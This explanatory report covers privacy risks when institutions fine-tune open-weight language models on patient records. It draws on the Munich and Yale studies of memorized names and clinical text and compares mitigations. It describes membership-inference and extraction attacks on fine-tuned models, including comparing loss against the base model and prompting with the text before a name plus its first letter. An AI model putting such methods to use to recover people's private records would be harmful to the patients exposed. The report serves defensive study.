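# Fine-tuning open-weight AI models on sensitive records: privacy and safety risks for institutions without AI specialists

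## What fine-tuning on private records involves, and what running a model locally protects

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. With most everyday chatbots, a company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send their text there. An institution with confidential records often cannot send them to outside servers, but it can download an open-weight language model and run it on machines it controls, which is called local deployment. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of the institution's own examples so that it does a particular job better. Hospitals have fine-tuned such models to draft letters and to pull facts out of reports.

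When a hospital runs a model on its own computer, the model processes a patient's record while the record is in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights in response to the records, producing a file that people can copy, query or lose. The privacy risk depends on how much of the records that file holds and who can get access to it. Fine-tuning can also change how often the model refuses harmful requests or makes things up, without anyone at the institution noticing.

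Data rules are much of the reason institutions turn to local models. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that many researchers who use health and survey data work inside secure environments with very little internet access, and that even looser agreements often forbid them to send data about individuals to an outside service. Lausanne University Hospital faced similar restrictions on patient data, so *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested only open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, a range that suited the hospital's own computers.

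### One clinic, from download to daily use

A hypothetical clinic wants a model to draft its letters to referring doctors. It has several thousand old letters, the visit notes they were based on, and no machine-learning staff.

The clinic first picks a model, and the model's number of parameters largely determines what machine the clinic needs. Nixon and colleagues estimate that a compressed model with 9 billion parameters runs on a standard laptop or a mainstream graphics card (GPU), and that models with 31 to 35 billion run on a single 24-gigabyte card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. All eight models they compared carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

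Someone then turns the records into training examples. The usual form is a pair, with the visit notes as the prompt and the finished letter as the desired answer. Software splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "socioeconomic" may become "socio" and "economic". At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The penalty for a single token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 6.6 bits. The loss over a text of n tokens is the average penalty:

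loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Which tokens enter that sum matters a good deal for privacy. In continued pretraining, the clinic trains on whole documents and every token counts, so the model is trained to predict the patient's name, street and insurance number too. The alternative is to count only the tokens of the desired answer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper behind the most common fine-tuning method, write that objective as the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The model uses the tokens of x to predict y, but it isn't penalized for failing to predict x itself. A clinic that trains a model this way to turn notes into diagnosis codes never directly trains it to predict the names in the notes.

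Letters are harder because the model is trained to produce the letter itself, including the patient's name and history. The model can copy some of that text from the notes in its prompt. Facts that appear in the old letter but not in the notes have to come from the model's weights, and training rewards the model for storing them.

An epoch is one pass through all the examples. The clinic will probably run several, training the model on the same letters repeatedly.

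*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that full fine-tuning, which alters every parameter, needs about 60 gigabytes of GPU memory for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra parameters instead and needs about 16. QLoRA, which also compresses the original model to 4 bits per parameter, needs 6. The clinic gives up little by using LoRA, which performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets in experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025).

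Training produces an adapter, the small file of extra parameters, which the clinic can load alongside the original model or merge with it into one file. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes the full process for a model that flags sensitive files. The project trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs, merged in the adapter, compressed the result to about 17 gigabytes, and distributed it through Ollama, a program that installs and runs local models with a single command. The finished model ran on a 32-gigabyte Mac, but training it took eight data-centre GPUs. The training examples were public or synthetic, so the project had no patient records to protect.

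### Why a small adapter can hold personal facts

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. The resulting matrix is W = W₀ + BA, apart from a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 parameters. At a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the original. The clinic can set the rank or, more likely, keep its software's default, and doubling the rank doubles the number of trained parameters. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

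An adapter file this small can still hold facts about patients. Those facts are short, and the original model already supplies the grammar, the medical vocabulary and the general structure of a letter, so the adapter only has to store what is specific to this clinic.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information LoRA adapters can store by training them on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so an adapter can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. On a very small test model, the adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, a little below the 3.6 bits that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated for whole models. A rank-16 adapter across a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate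 that, at 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they measured had 1.5 billion parameters.

A random eight-digit patient number takes up about 26 bits, so 10 megabytes could hold about 3 million of them. Ordinary prose compresses better than random digits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates the loss on typical training text at around 1 bit per token, which is a rough upper limit on the space needed to memorize it. If the imagined clinic has 5,000 letters of 800 tokens each, memorizing them would take up to about 4 million bits, a twentieth of the adapter's estimated capacity.

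To measure how much ordinary training stores, Tan and colleagues planted invented secrets in a training set of fictitious personnel records and trained a small Qwen model on it for three epochs. When an eight-digit identifier occurred once in the data, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits, which leaves odds of roughly one in four million of guessing it. For identifiers that occurred 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits on average, and the odds rose to about one in six. Repetition is therefore the risk for a clinic to watch, because a patient with a chronic illness may have thirty letters in the archive, all with the same name, birth date and diagnosis.

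Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with a measure designed to catch plagiarism and found almost no copying of training text after LoRA, far less than after full fine-tuning. Bossy and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten when several parties trained a model together without pooling their data, and it also reduced memorization in ordinary centralized training. These results make LoRA the better choice for a clinic, but they concern the reproduction of phrases and sentences, and a model can reveal a diagnosis without reproducing the sentence it came from.

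### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a model's retention of particular text or facts from its training data, beyond the data's general patterns. A fine-tuned model that closes every letter the way the clinic's doctors do has learned a pattern. If it completes "Mrs Keller, born on" with the right date, and the date is not in the prompt, it has very likely memorized the date. It might also have guessed, so a careful test gives the same prompt to the untuned baseline, the model as it was before fine-tuning.

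Extraction means recovering training text or personal facts from a model by querying it. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or something close to it, and works out from the model's behaviour whether that record was in the training data. Learning this can be harmful on its own. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis. NIST also notes that attackers can use membership inference as a step in extraction.

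An attacker's chances depend heavily on the kind of access they have. Someone who can only type prompts and read answers in a chat window has what security researchers call black-box access. The institution can log those prompts, limit their number and shut the service down. Someone with a copy of the weights has white-box access. They can run the model on their own machine and read the exact probability of every token, and the institution cannot log their prompts, limit them or recall the copy.

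Ran and colleagues show how an attacker can use a fine-tuned model's weights to infer whether a text was in its training set. A model usually has a lower loss on texts it was trained on, but some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss alone is weak evidence. The attacker can therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the public base model. If the fine-tuned model predicts a letter much better than the base model does, the letter was probably in the training set. An adapter does not work without its base model, and the accompanying description normally names that model, so the attacker knows which one to use for the comparison.

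With Llama-2, and with training settings chosen to avoid overfitting, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 on a set of medical exam questions. This means they ranked a random training text above a random outside text about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. That is well above chance, but it falls well short of proving that any single patient's record was in the training data. Results may also differ for clinical letters.

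### What local deployment removes, and who can still reach the model

Running a model locally keeps the records from an outside AI provider, which for many institutions is what makes the project permissible. This protection holds only if the training is local too. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) explains that researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on Thinking Machines Lab's training service, Tinker, to avoid running the hardware themselves. A clinic without a suitable graphics card will be tempted to do the same, but if it uploads its letters to a rented training service, it has disclosed them to an outsider, even if the finished model runs locally.

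| Who | What they can reach | Effect of local deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI provider | Prompts and training records | Removes this access, if training is local too |
| Staff and other permitted users | The model's answers | None |
| A thief, or an employee who leaves with the files | The weights, and perhaps the training examples stored beside them | None; the institution now has to guard these files itself |
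| Strangers on the internet | Any model server open to outside connections | Can create this risk |
| Partners or the public, after the institution shares an adapter | The adapter, permanently | None |

The staff entry in the table is the least dramatic but probably deserves the most thought. A records system can check who may open which chart, but a model's weights carry no such permissions, so a receptionist's questions could draw out whatever the model has retained from the psychiatrist's letters. The same applies to patients if the clinic lets them use the model, for example through a chat box on its website.

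People are tempted to share adapters because they are small. Thinking Machines Lab lists easy transfer between machines as an advantage of LoRA, and Ran and colleagues cite a count of more than 12,000 LoRA models on the public site Hugging Face by the end of 2023. A hospital that would never email its letters to a partner might well email an adapter trained on them. *Fine-Tuning a Local LLaMA-3 Large Language Model for Automated Privacy-Preserving Physician Letter* (2024) warns against treating the two so differently. Researchers had proposed sharing weights between hospitals to protect privacy in models that outline organs and tumours on scans, but according to the paper, nobody can rule out that a language model trained on letters would reveal private information.

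Keeping the records and the model on site also does not settle whether the institution may train on those records. Patients gave their details for treatment. In the Lausanne study, the hospital's legal department found that the researchers did not need formal ethics committee approval, but the researchers still used only data from patients who had already given informed consent.

Two technical choices reduce what any of these parties can recover. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one training example can change the model. Retrieval keeps records out of the weights by looking them up when someone asks a question.

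### Who fine-tunes on their own records

The hospital in the physician-letter study is the closest match to the imagined clinic. Its radiation oncology team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model with QLoRA on 14,479 of the hospital's own German-language letters. This took 58 hours on one workstation with a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. The team reports that the letters "could easily be downloaded and processed", which helped the project but is a little worrying for patients' privacy.

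Other hospital projects have needed far fewer records. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* presents Strata, a "low-code" library for extracting facts from medical reports. A Llama model fine-tuned on one GPU with 43 to 100 reports per task did about as well as a second human annotator. The software now supports several research databases at its developers' institutions. The *MedSlice* project used fewer than 500 clinical notes to train small models to divide such notes into sections. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, which used health records from South Asia, recommends local fine-tuning as a practical option for hospitals with little computing power.

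There is less evidence from outside medicine. Bridgewater's model learned from its investors' judgments to sort financial documents, and reached 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for the best commercial model in the comparison. We can infer little from this case about leakage from clinical letters, partly because the model was trained with rewards for correct answers. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted secrets, a model trained with a reward-based method stored none of them, because it rarely or never produced the secrets and so gave the reward little or nothing to reinforce. In law, CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026) relays a Financial Times report about a legal version of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which is too large for a small firm to run on an office computer.

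Each of these cases involves a research team, a large hospital or a wealthy company. Published accounts of a family practice, a two-partner law office or a school fine-tuning a model on its own files are very hard to find, and nobody appears to have counted how many do it. The scarcity of accounts is weak evidence that it does not happen, because such places have no reason to write papers about their software, and an enthusiastic employee could carry out a project that needs 43 reports and one graphics card.

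## Patient names in a Munich hospital's discharge summaries

A model fine-tuned to turn patient records into diagnosis codes or treatment plans could memorize the patients' names, even though its output doesn't need to include them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested for this at the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on German records from the orthopaedics department, for tasks whose answers contained no names, and then tried to extract the names from the models.

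The larger dataset consisted of 26,306 discharge summaries from 1996 to 2014. The model read a patient's history and treatment and wrote the follow-up plan, which came near the end of the original document. Some of the original plans contained people's names, so before training, the team masked every name it found in them. The smaller dataset consisted of 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours, from which the model extracted a few facts, such as whether a tumour was benign.

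Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and QLoRA at rank 8. Training ran for 10 to 25 epochs, depending on the dataset, and stopped once results on held-out records no longer improved. The team chose its settings for task performance and ignored privacy, as a clinic following an online guide probably would. Fine-tuning improved the model's follow-up plans, raising their similarity score from 0.52 to 0.71 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

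### How the test works

The researchers test whether a model has memorized a name by giving it the 50 tokens that precede the name in the original record and letting it continue the text. If a record reads "we report on our patient Mr Huber", the prompt ends with "Mr". The enhanced version of the test adds the name's first letter, "H".

An attacker would therefore need the exact wording around the name. Szep and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model and has part of the training data with the names removed. A research partner with a de-identified dataset could be in that position. A successful attack would put a name back on an anonymous medical history.

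The team counted successes in two ways. The strict count includes only names that match the one that comes next in the original text, allowing for small spelling differences. The loose count, which the team calls cross-memorization, includes any name that occurs anywhere in the dataset. The discharge summaries contain 113,755 mentions of names, including doctors' names, so a model can score well on the loose count by writing common German surnames.

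In the plain test, Llama 3.2 1B got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. In the first-letter test, it got 25 right before and 91 after. Even if the researchers tested only a fifth of the 113,755 mentions, 91 would be 0.4% of those tested.

The figure of 91 also makes the effect look larger than it was. Those 91 correct answers involved only 15 different names, the same number as the untuned baseline produced. The team repeated the training four times with different random seeds, and the strict count was 36, 29, 36 and 36. The five runs averaged 46 correct answers and 14 different names. On the pathology reports, the strict count was zero before and after fine-tuning in both tests.

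### Why an untuned model gets names right

The untuned Llama model completed 25 names correctly, although it had almost certainly never seen the hospital's private records. It could have copied a name from the preceding 50 tokens, which sometimes already contain it, or guessed a common surname, such as "Müller" after "Herr M". It may also have learned a senior surgeon's name from journal articles and public websites in its original training data. Larger models tend to be better at completing names this way. Untuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, got 51 names right in the plain test, more than any model in the study did after ordinary fine-tuning.

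Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much a model's correct completions of personal details depend on clues in the prompt. They tested models on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' original training data, in 32 languages. Their largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. On average, 90% of a correctly completed address overlapped with text in the prompt, compared with 50% for the failures. When they counted only the addresses with little overlap, successes fell to almost zero. The models also completed addresses that had never been in their training data when the prompt contained enough clues. The study did not cover fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmless, but it does show that a correct completion is weak evidence of memorization unless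 the same prompt fails on a model that never saw the record.

When the researchers in the Munich study presented the test as a data recovery task, the fine-tuned 1B model produced 17,725 different names from the hospital's records by the loose count. The untuned model scored 17,282 with the same prompt, so nearly all of those names must have come from something other than fine-tuning. The models probably repeated the passage in the prompt, names included, as models often do when asked to recover a text. The strict count with this prompt was two, both before and after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues nevertheless take the increase over the plain test as a sign that the plain test greatly underestimates memorization.

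Raw counts can also be too low. The team had masked the names in the follow-up plans, so the fine-tuned model learned to write masks, and the number of masks in its output rose from 1,788 to 4,507. Each mask counts as a failure to recover the name, even if the model's weights contain it.

A more sensitive measurement did show that the 1B model gave clearly higher probabilities to the tokens of the real names after fine-tuning. Some of that increase may be memorization, but a model adapted to German hospital letters will also be better at predicting where names appear and what German names look like. Testing the model on names from letters it had not trained on would help separate memorization from this general adaptation.

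### Whether training covered the records or only the answers

Szep and colleagues write that the names appear only in the inputs and not in the training targets, which suggests that they trained on the answers alone. They used Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, and their appendix lists many of its settings, but not the one that controls whether input tokens count toward the loss.

A clinic could also easily miss the setting. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the software trains only on the answers by default if the examples are stored as pairs of prompt and completion. If they are stored as conversations, the user has to switch on an option to train only on the model's replies. So a clinic could train its model to predict every patient's name without intending to.

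Whether training penalizes the model for failing to predict the training prompts has a large effect on what an attacker can recover. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that extracting the prompts became infeasible once training no longer applied this penalty.

A model trained only on the answers can still memorize private details in them. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The training data included 64 invented customers, each with a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the prompt also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and couldn't recall it without seeing it, even after 64 repetitions. The right code typically ranked no higher than about 4,350th of the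 10,000 possibilities, close to chance. When the prompt left the code out, 16 repetitions were enough for the right code to rank first for at least half of the customers.

The Munich tasks are safer in this respect because their answers contained no names. The imagined clinic's letter-writing model is riskier. When an old letter includes a fact missing from the visit notes, the clinic is training the model in the same way that made the codes in Schwarzschild and colleagues' study recoverable.

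### Repetition, model size, language and rank

In the Munich data, how often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variance in how often the model produced it. This is weak evidence about how repetition affects memorization, because the comparison used the loose count from the first-letter test, which includes lucky guesses at common surnames. It therefore does little to contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that an adapter stored far more of an identifier when it occurred 16 times than when it occurred once. Their identifiers were random digits, which a model can hardly produce without memorizing them.

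The number of letters about a patient is also a poor predictor of risk. Names in the headers of the discharge summaries were among the most frequent in the dataset, yet the model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, about tenfold. Timing also affects memorization. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, its typical rank rose from about 1,000th to about 90th of 10,000. A patient with thirty letters is probably still at greater risk than a patient with one, but a clinic can't assume the patient with one letter is safe.

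Szep and colleagues repeated the discharge-summary experiment with seven models. The table gives the strict counts before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Plain test | First-letter test | Different names, first-letter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 41 → 29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 9 → 12 |
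| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 24 → 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 44 → 36 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 12 → 19 |

In the first-letter test, the count rose for all four models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and fell for the three larger ones. The larger models were better at completing names before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have reduced that general ability while adding a few memorized names. Comparing only the totals would miss those names, so the drop doesn't show that larger models are safer to fine-tune. A better test would list the names that only the fine-tuned model gets right.

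The evidence on language comes from a third dataset, of synthetic financial documents in seven languages. Recovery rates for English and Spanish were about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than for German, Italian and Swedish. English supplied 48% of the personal details in the training data and Spanish only 8%, so the amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern. This evidence is weak, because the invented names were often repetitive ("John Doe" was one) and fine-tuning raised the overall recovery rate only from 10.0% to 11.3%.

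Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 gave the 1B model eight times as many trainable parameters. The strict count in the first-letter test stayed at 40, while the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. Even the smaller adapter had 5.6 million parameters, which could hold more than a megabyte at Tan and colleagues' estimate of 2 bits each. A lack of capacity evidently did not keep the names out, and a clinic gains little privacy by choosing a low rank.

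Names were also the exception among personal details. The total recovered across all the types the team tested in the discharge summaries, including postal codes, fell after fine-tuning. According to Szep and colleagues, the untuned model produces many plausible postal codes and dates, some of which happen to be right, and fine-tuning replaces this general tendency with the style of the hospital's documents.

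### Four protections

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other ways to reduce memorization. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model to give lower probabilities to a list of known names. Regularization does much the same during fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the fine-tuned model on pairs of passages, one with names and one with masks, to prefer the masked version.

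Regularization raised the strict count for the 1B model instead of lowering it. The count reached 2,006 in the plain test and 6,841 in the first-letter test, where it involved 142 different names. The team attributes the increase to conflicting training objectives. Someone who applied this method without testing the model would have wrongly believed it was safer.

The other three methods did better. The table shows averages over three to five training runs of the 1B model on the discharge summaries, with a single figure for the untuned baseline.

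| Method | Strict count, first-letter test | Different names, loose count, first-letter test | Similarity to real plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 25 | 3,974 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 3,640 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 27 | 2,318 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 3,872 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 31 | 2,512 | 0.72 |

The paper reports that even the best methods removed only about 40% of the strict recoveries, and concludes that there is substantial room for improvement. Differential privacy appears more effective when compared with the baseline. It lowered the average from 46 to 27, and a model that had not been trained on the records scored 25, so training on them accounted for little of what remained.

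Szep and colleagues also report that differential privacy cut the loose count by over 60%, more than any other method. In one pair of runs, the number of different names in the first-letter test fell from 4,453 to 1,589. But results varied widely. Another run with the same privacy setting gave 3,796 names, no better than the average for ordinary fine-tuning, and a run with a stricter setting gave 5,994, which is worse. The team describes the training as unstable. It often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. A clinic without machine-learning staff would find this hard to manage.

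With Llama 3.1 8B, differential privacy did not reduce the strict count in the first-letter test (50, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning). DPO reduced it to 3 but made the plans somewhat worse. The untuned model had scored 83, so a count of 3 means that the model has largely stopped writing names, including those it could have guessed. The names may still be in the weights, and someone with a copy of the model could look for them in other ways.

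DPO and unlearning also require locating the names. The Munich team found them with search patterns, a second language model and manual review. A clinic that had done this could simply mask the names in its records before training, so that the training data would contain only those the search had missed.

### How much risk this shows for a small fine-tune

The risk that someone recovers a name by querying the model looks low for a small model with a narrow task and no names in its answers. The attacker needs the exact text before the name and usually its first letter too. Even with these, the fine-tuned 1B model produced about 14 different names, roughly as many as the untuned model. The attacker also can't easily tell which of the model's many answers are right. Some of the names are doctors', which are often public.

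The result covers less than a hospital might want. Szep and colleagues did not try attacks that use the models' weights, and they call their main test an approximate lower bound on what an attacker could extract. They also looked for identifiers rather than medical facts, but a neighbour or employer would already know the patient's name and want the diagnosis.

The Munich researchers also took more care with the data than many institutions would. They masked the names in every answer, kept the records and the fine-tuned weights inside the hospital, and ran the test that showed regularization had failed. Training a model to write complete letters, or training it on whole records, directly favors storing names and histories, so the low counts from Munich don't apply to a clinic that does either.

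## Ten thousand inpatient records at Yale New Haven

The fine-tuned models in Munich revealed few names, but a team at Yale found far more memorization in models with a similarly narrow task. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models to suggest diagnoses for hospital patients. They left names and dates in the records to measure how many the models would reproduce.

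The team used the most recent record from each of 13,000 people who were admitted as inpatients through a Yale New Haven emergency department between 2014 and 2024. Each prompt contained the doctor's account of the present illness, its date and the relevant laboratory results. The desired answer was a list of diagnoses. The team trained on 10,000 records and kept the other 3,000 for validation and testing.

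Both models have 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-Instruct is a general-purpose model, while Med-Llama-3 is a Llama 3 model with continued pretraining on medical text. The team fine-tuned both with QLoRA, as the Munich team did, at a rank of 64.

Fine-tuning made the models more useful. Llama-3-Instruct's first suggestion was correct for 48.6% of test patients before fine-tuning and 54.8% after. At least one of its first three suggestions was correct for 69.0% of patients before and 71.4% after. Accuracy improved more in some specialties, by 11.0 percentage points in cardiology and 12.6 in nephrology.

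### How much text the models reproduced

To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the opening of a training record, let it continue the text, and compared the result with the real record. They counted a record as memorized if at least 30 consecutive tokens of the continuation, roughly 20 words, matched the original exactly. The memorized share is the percentage of records that met this threshold.

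| Model | 50-token prompt | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, untuned | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.69% | 4.17% | 7.24% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, fine-tuned | 2.29% | 3.89% | 17.26% | 23.82% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3, untuned | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.03% | 5.18% | 8.82% |
| Med-Llama-3, fine-tuned | 4.63% | 7.53% | 22.27% | 25.88% | 30.52% |

The untuned models' matches must come from clues in the prompt. Hospital notes are highly repetitive. For example, laboratory results follow a fixed layout, and doctors paste in the same paragraph twice. A longer prompt gives any model more repetitive text to copy or continue.

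For a fine-tuned model, a longer prompt probably also helps to single out one patient. Fifty tokens about an elderly woman with high blood pressure and chest pain could describe hundreds of people. Two hundred tokens may describe only one, and a model that has stored her record is then more likely to continue with her text. The figures for Llama-3-Instruct fit this explanation. The gap between the fine-tuned and untuned versions grows from 2.3 percentage points with 50 tokens to 16.6 with 200. With 500 tokens it grows only to 20.9, and between 200 and 500 tokens the untuned model's figure rises more than half as much as the fine-tuned model's.

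The 28.17% figure applies to an attacker who already knows much of the record. Based on the dataset's totals, records average about 825 tokens, so a 500-token prompt contains well over half of an average record. The 50-token prompt is closer to what an outsider might have, although few outsiders would know even 50 tokens word for word.

Some of the matches are also harmless. A phrase such as "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" appears in many chest X-ray reports, and a model that has learned the hospital's standard phrases will reproduce them for patients it has never seen. When the team reviewed 400 long passages that another model, Meditron, had reproduced from clinical guidelines, 192 contained the same website disclaimer. The comparison with the untuned model doesn't remove this effect, because the untuned model hasn't learned the hospital's phrasing. Running the same test on the 3,000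 records held out of training would have shown how much of the increase came from phrasing, but Li and colleagues report the memorized share only for the training records.

The Yale models reproduced text from the doctors' notes in their prompts, even though the desired answers were only lists of diagnoses. This suggests that the models were trained to predict the notes as well as the diagnoses, but the methods section doesn't specify whether they were. If they were, a clinic that stores its training examples in the wrong format could see similar results.

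Li and colleagues also tested models that had undergone continued pretraining, which uses whole documents by design. Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on a large mix of medical text that included intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital. With a 50-token prompt, its memorized share on those notes was 15.32%, compared with 0.10% for the Llama 2 model it was built on.

### Which of the 3,192 identifiers point to a patient

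The team ran an automatic detector on the fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct's outputs for all 10,000 training records, then checked each identifier it flagged against the patient's real record. They confirmed 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

Many of these would not identify anyone. Safe Harbor, the US standard that lists 18 types of identifier to remove from health records, lets an institution keep any age under 90 and any year that stands alone, as Burkin (2026) notes in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*. The institution can therefore keep "a 67-year-old man" but must remove the exact day of his admission. Li and colleagues count dates and ages together, so the number that would have to be removed under this standard is unknown.

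The 901 names include clinicians' names. The paper's example is a radiologist's signature at the end of a scan report, and a model can easily memorize the name of a radiologist who signs thousands of reports. Safe Harbor does not require institutions to remove physicians' names, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020). Li and colleagues don't say how many of the 901 names belonged to patients or relatives, and it may have been a small minority. Even if only one in twenty did, the models produced about 45 mentions of people whose names should never have left the hospital.

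A doctor's name can also help someone find a patient. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician, but no patient names or addresses. Researchers compared the data with news reports and uniquely matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

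The total of 3,192 probably overstates what the model memorized. Li and colleagues give no count for the untuned model, which in Munich guessed a fair number of names correctly. They also checked identifiers against the whole record, including the part in the prompt, so a date the model copied from its prompt could count as reproduced.

### Why the most accurate version had already memorized records

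After each epoch, the team measured the model's loss on the validation records, which it had not trained on. They kept the version with the lowest loss. This technique, early stopping, is a common guard against overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

The researchers saved a copy of Med-Llama-3 after each of the first ten epochs to see how memorization developed. Validation loss fell until epoch 7, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked. But the memorized share had already risen substantially by epoch 3 or 4. With 100-token prompts, the share was 0.06% before training, 7.53% at epoch 7 and 11.61% at epoch 10.

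Stopping at epoch 7 instead of epoch 10 therefore avoided about a third of the memorization and gave a more accurate model, which is reason enough to stop early. Early stopping can't prevent the rest because validation loss doesn't measure memorization. It is calculated on other patients' records, so it barely changes when the model stores a sentence about Mrs Keller's fall on an icy pavement. The same epoch of training teaches the model general lessons about diagnosis, which lowers the loss. The loss rises only once the stored details start to worsen predictions for new patients, and by then the model may have held them for several epochs.

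A clinic could stop training at epoch 2 or 3 and accept lower accuracy. To find out how much this protected privacy, it would need to prompt each saved version with the openings of its own training records, as the Yale team did.

Training settings can also greatly affect memorization. PMC-LLaMA, a published medical model with 13 billion parameters, had a memorized share of 18.20% on the exam questions used to fine-tune it. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, their version had a share of 3.00%. They suspect that the original developers trained the model for too long. For the patient records, the Yale team used a cautious learning rate, one-twentieth of the rate they used for exam questions. In Munich, raising the learning rate about tenfold led the model to memorize names it had not memorized at the lower rate, so a clinic that uses a higher rate than Yale's might see more memorization.

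An institution can't count on further training to erase what a model has memorized. The researchers compared the long passages that Meditron reproduced from clinical guidelines before and after it was fine-tuned on exam questions. Of the passages that at least one version reproduced, 62% to 87% were reproduced by both, depending on the length of the prompt.

### Removing identifiers before training

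De-identification means removing or masking names, dates and other identifiers before anyone uses the records. Fine-tuning can't store a patient's name that isn't in the training data, so even someone who steals the weights can't extract it. This protection also doesn't depend on the learning rate, the number of epochs or the format of the examples, all of which a clinic could easily get wrong. A model that suggests diagnoses doesn't need patients' names, so removing them should reduce its accuracy very little.

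A hospital can now do this without sending its notes to an outside company. Burkin's free toolkit, DeidSharp, combines fixed search rules, a smaller model trained to spot identifiers in clinical notes, and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. It ran on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. If any of its detectors fails, the software returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a finished one.

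In its most thorough configuration, the toolkit missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but nearly half of the passages it removed were not identifiers. It found 95.3% of the invented identifiers that Burkin had inserted into hospital discharge summaries. Each summary contained about 59 identifiers, so the toolkit missed nearly three per summary on average, almost all of them names. Asking the language model to check its own work made the results worse, because it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

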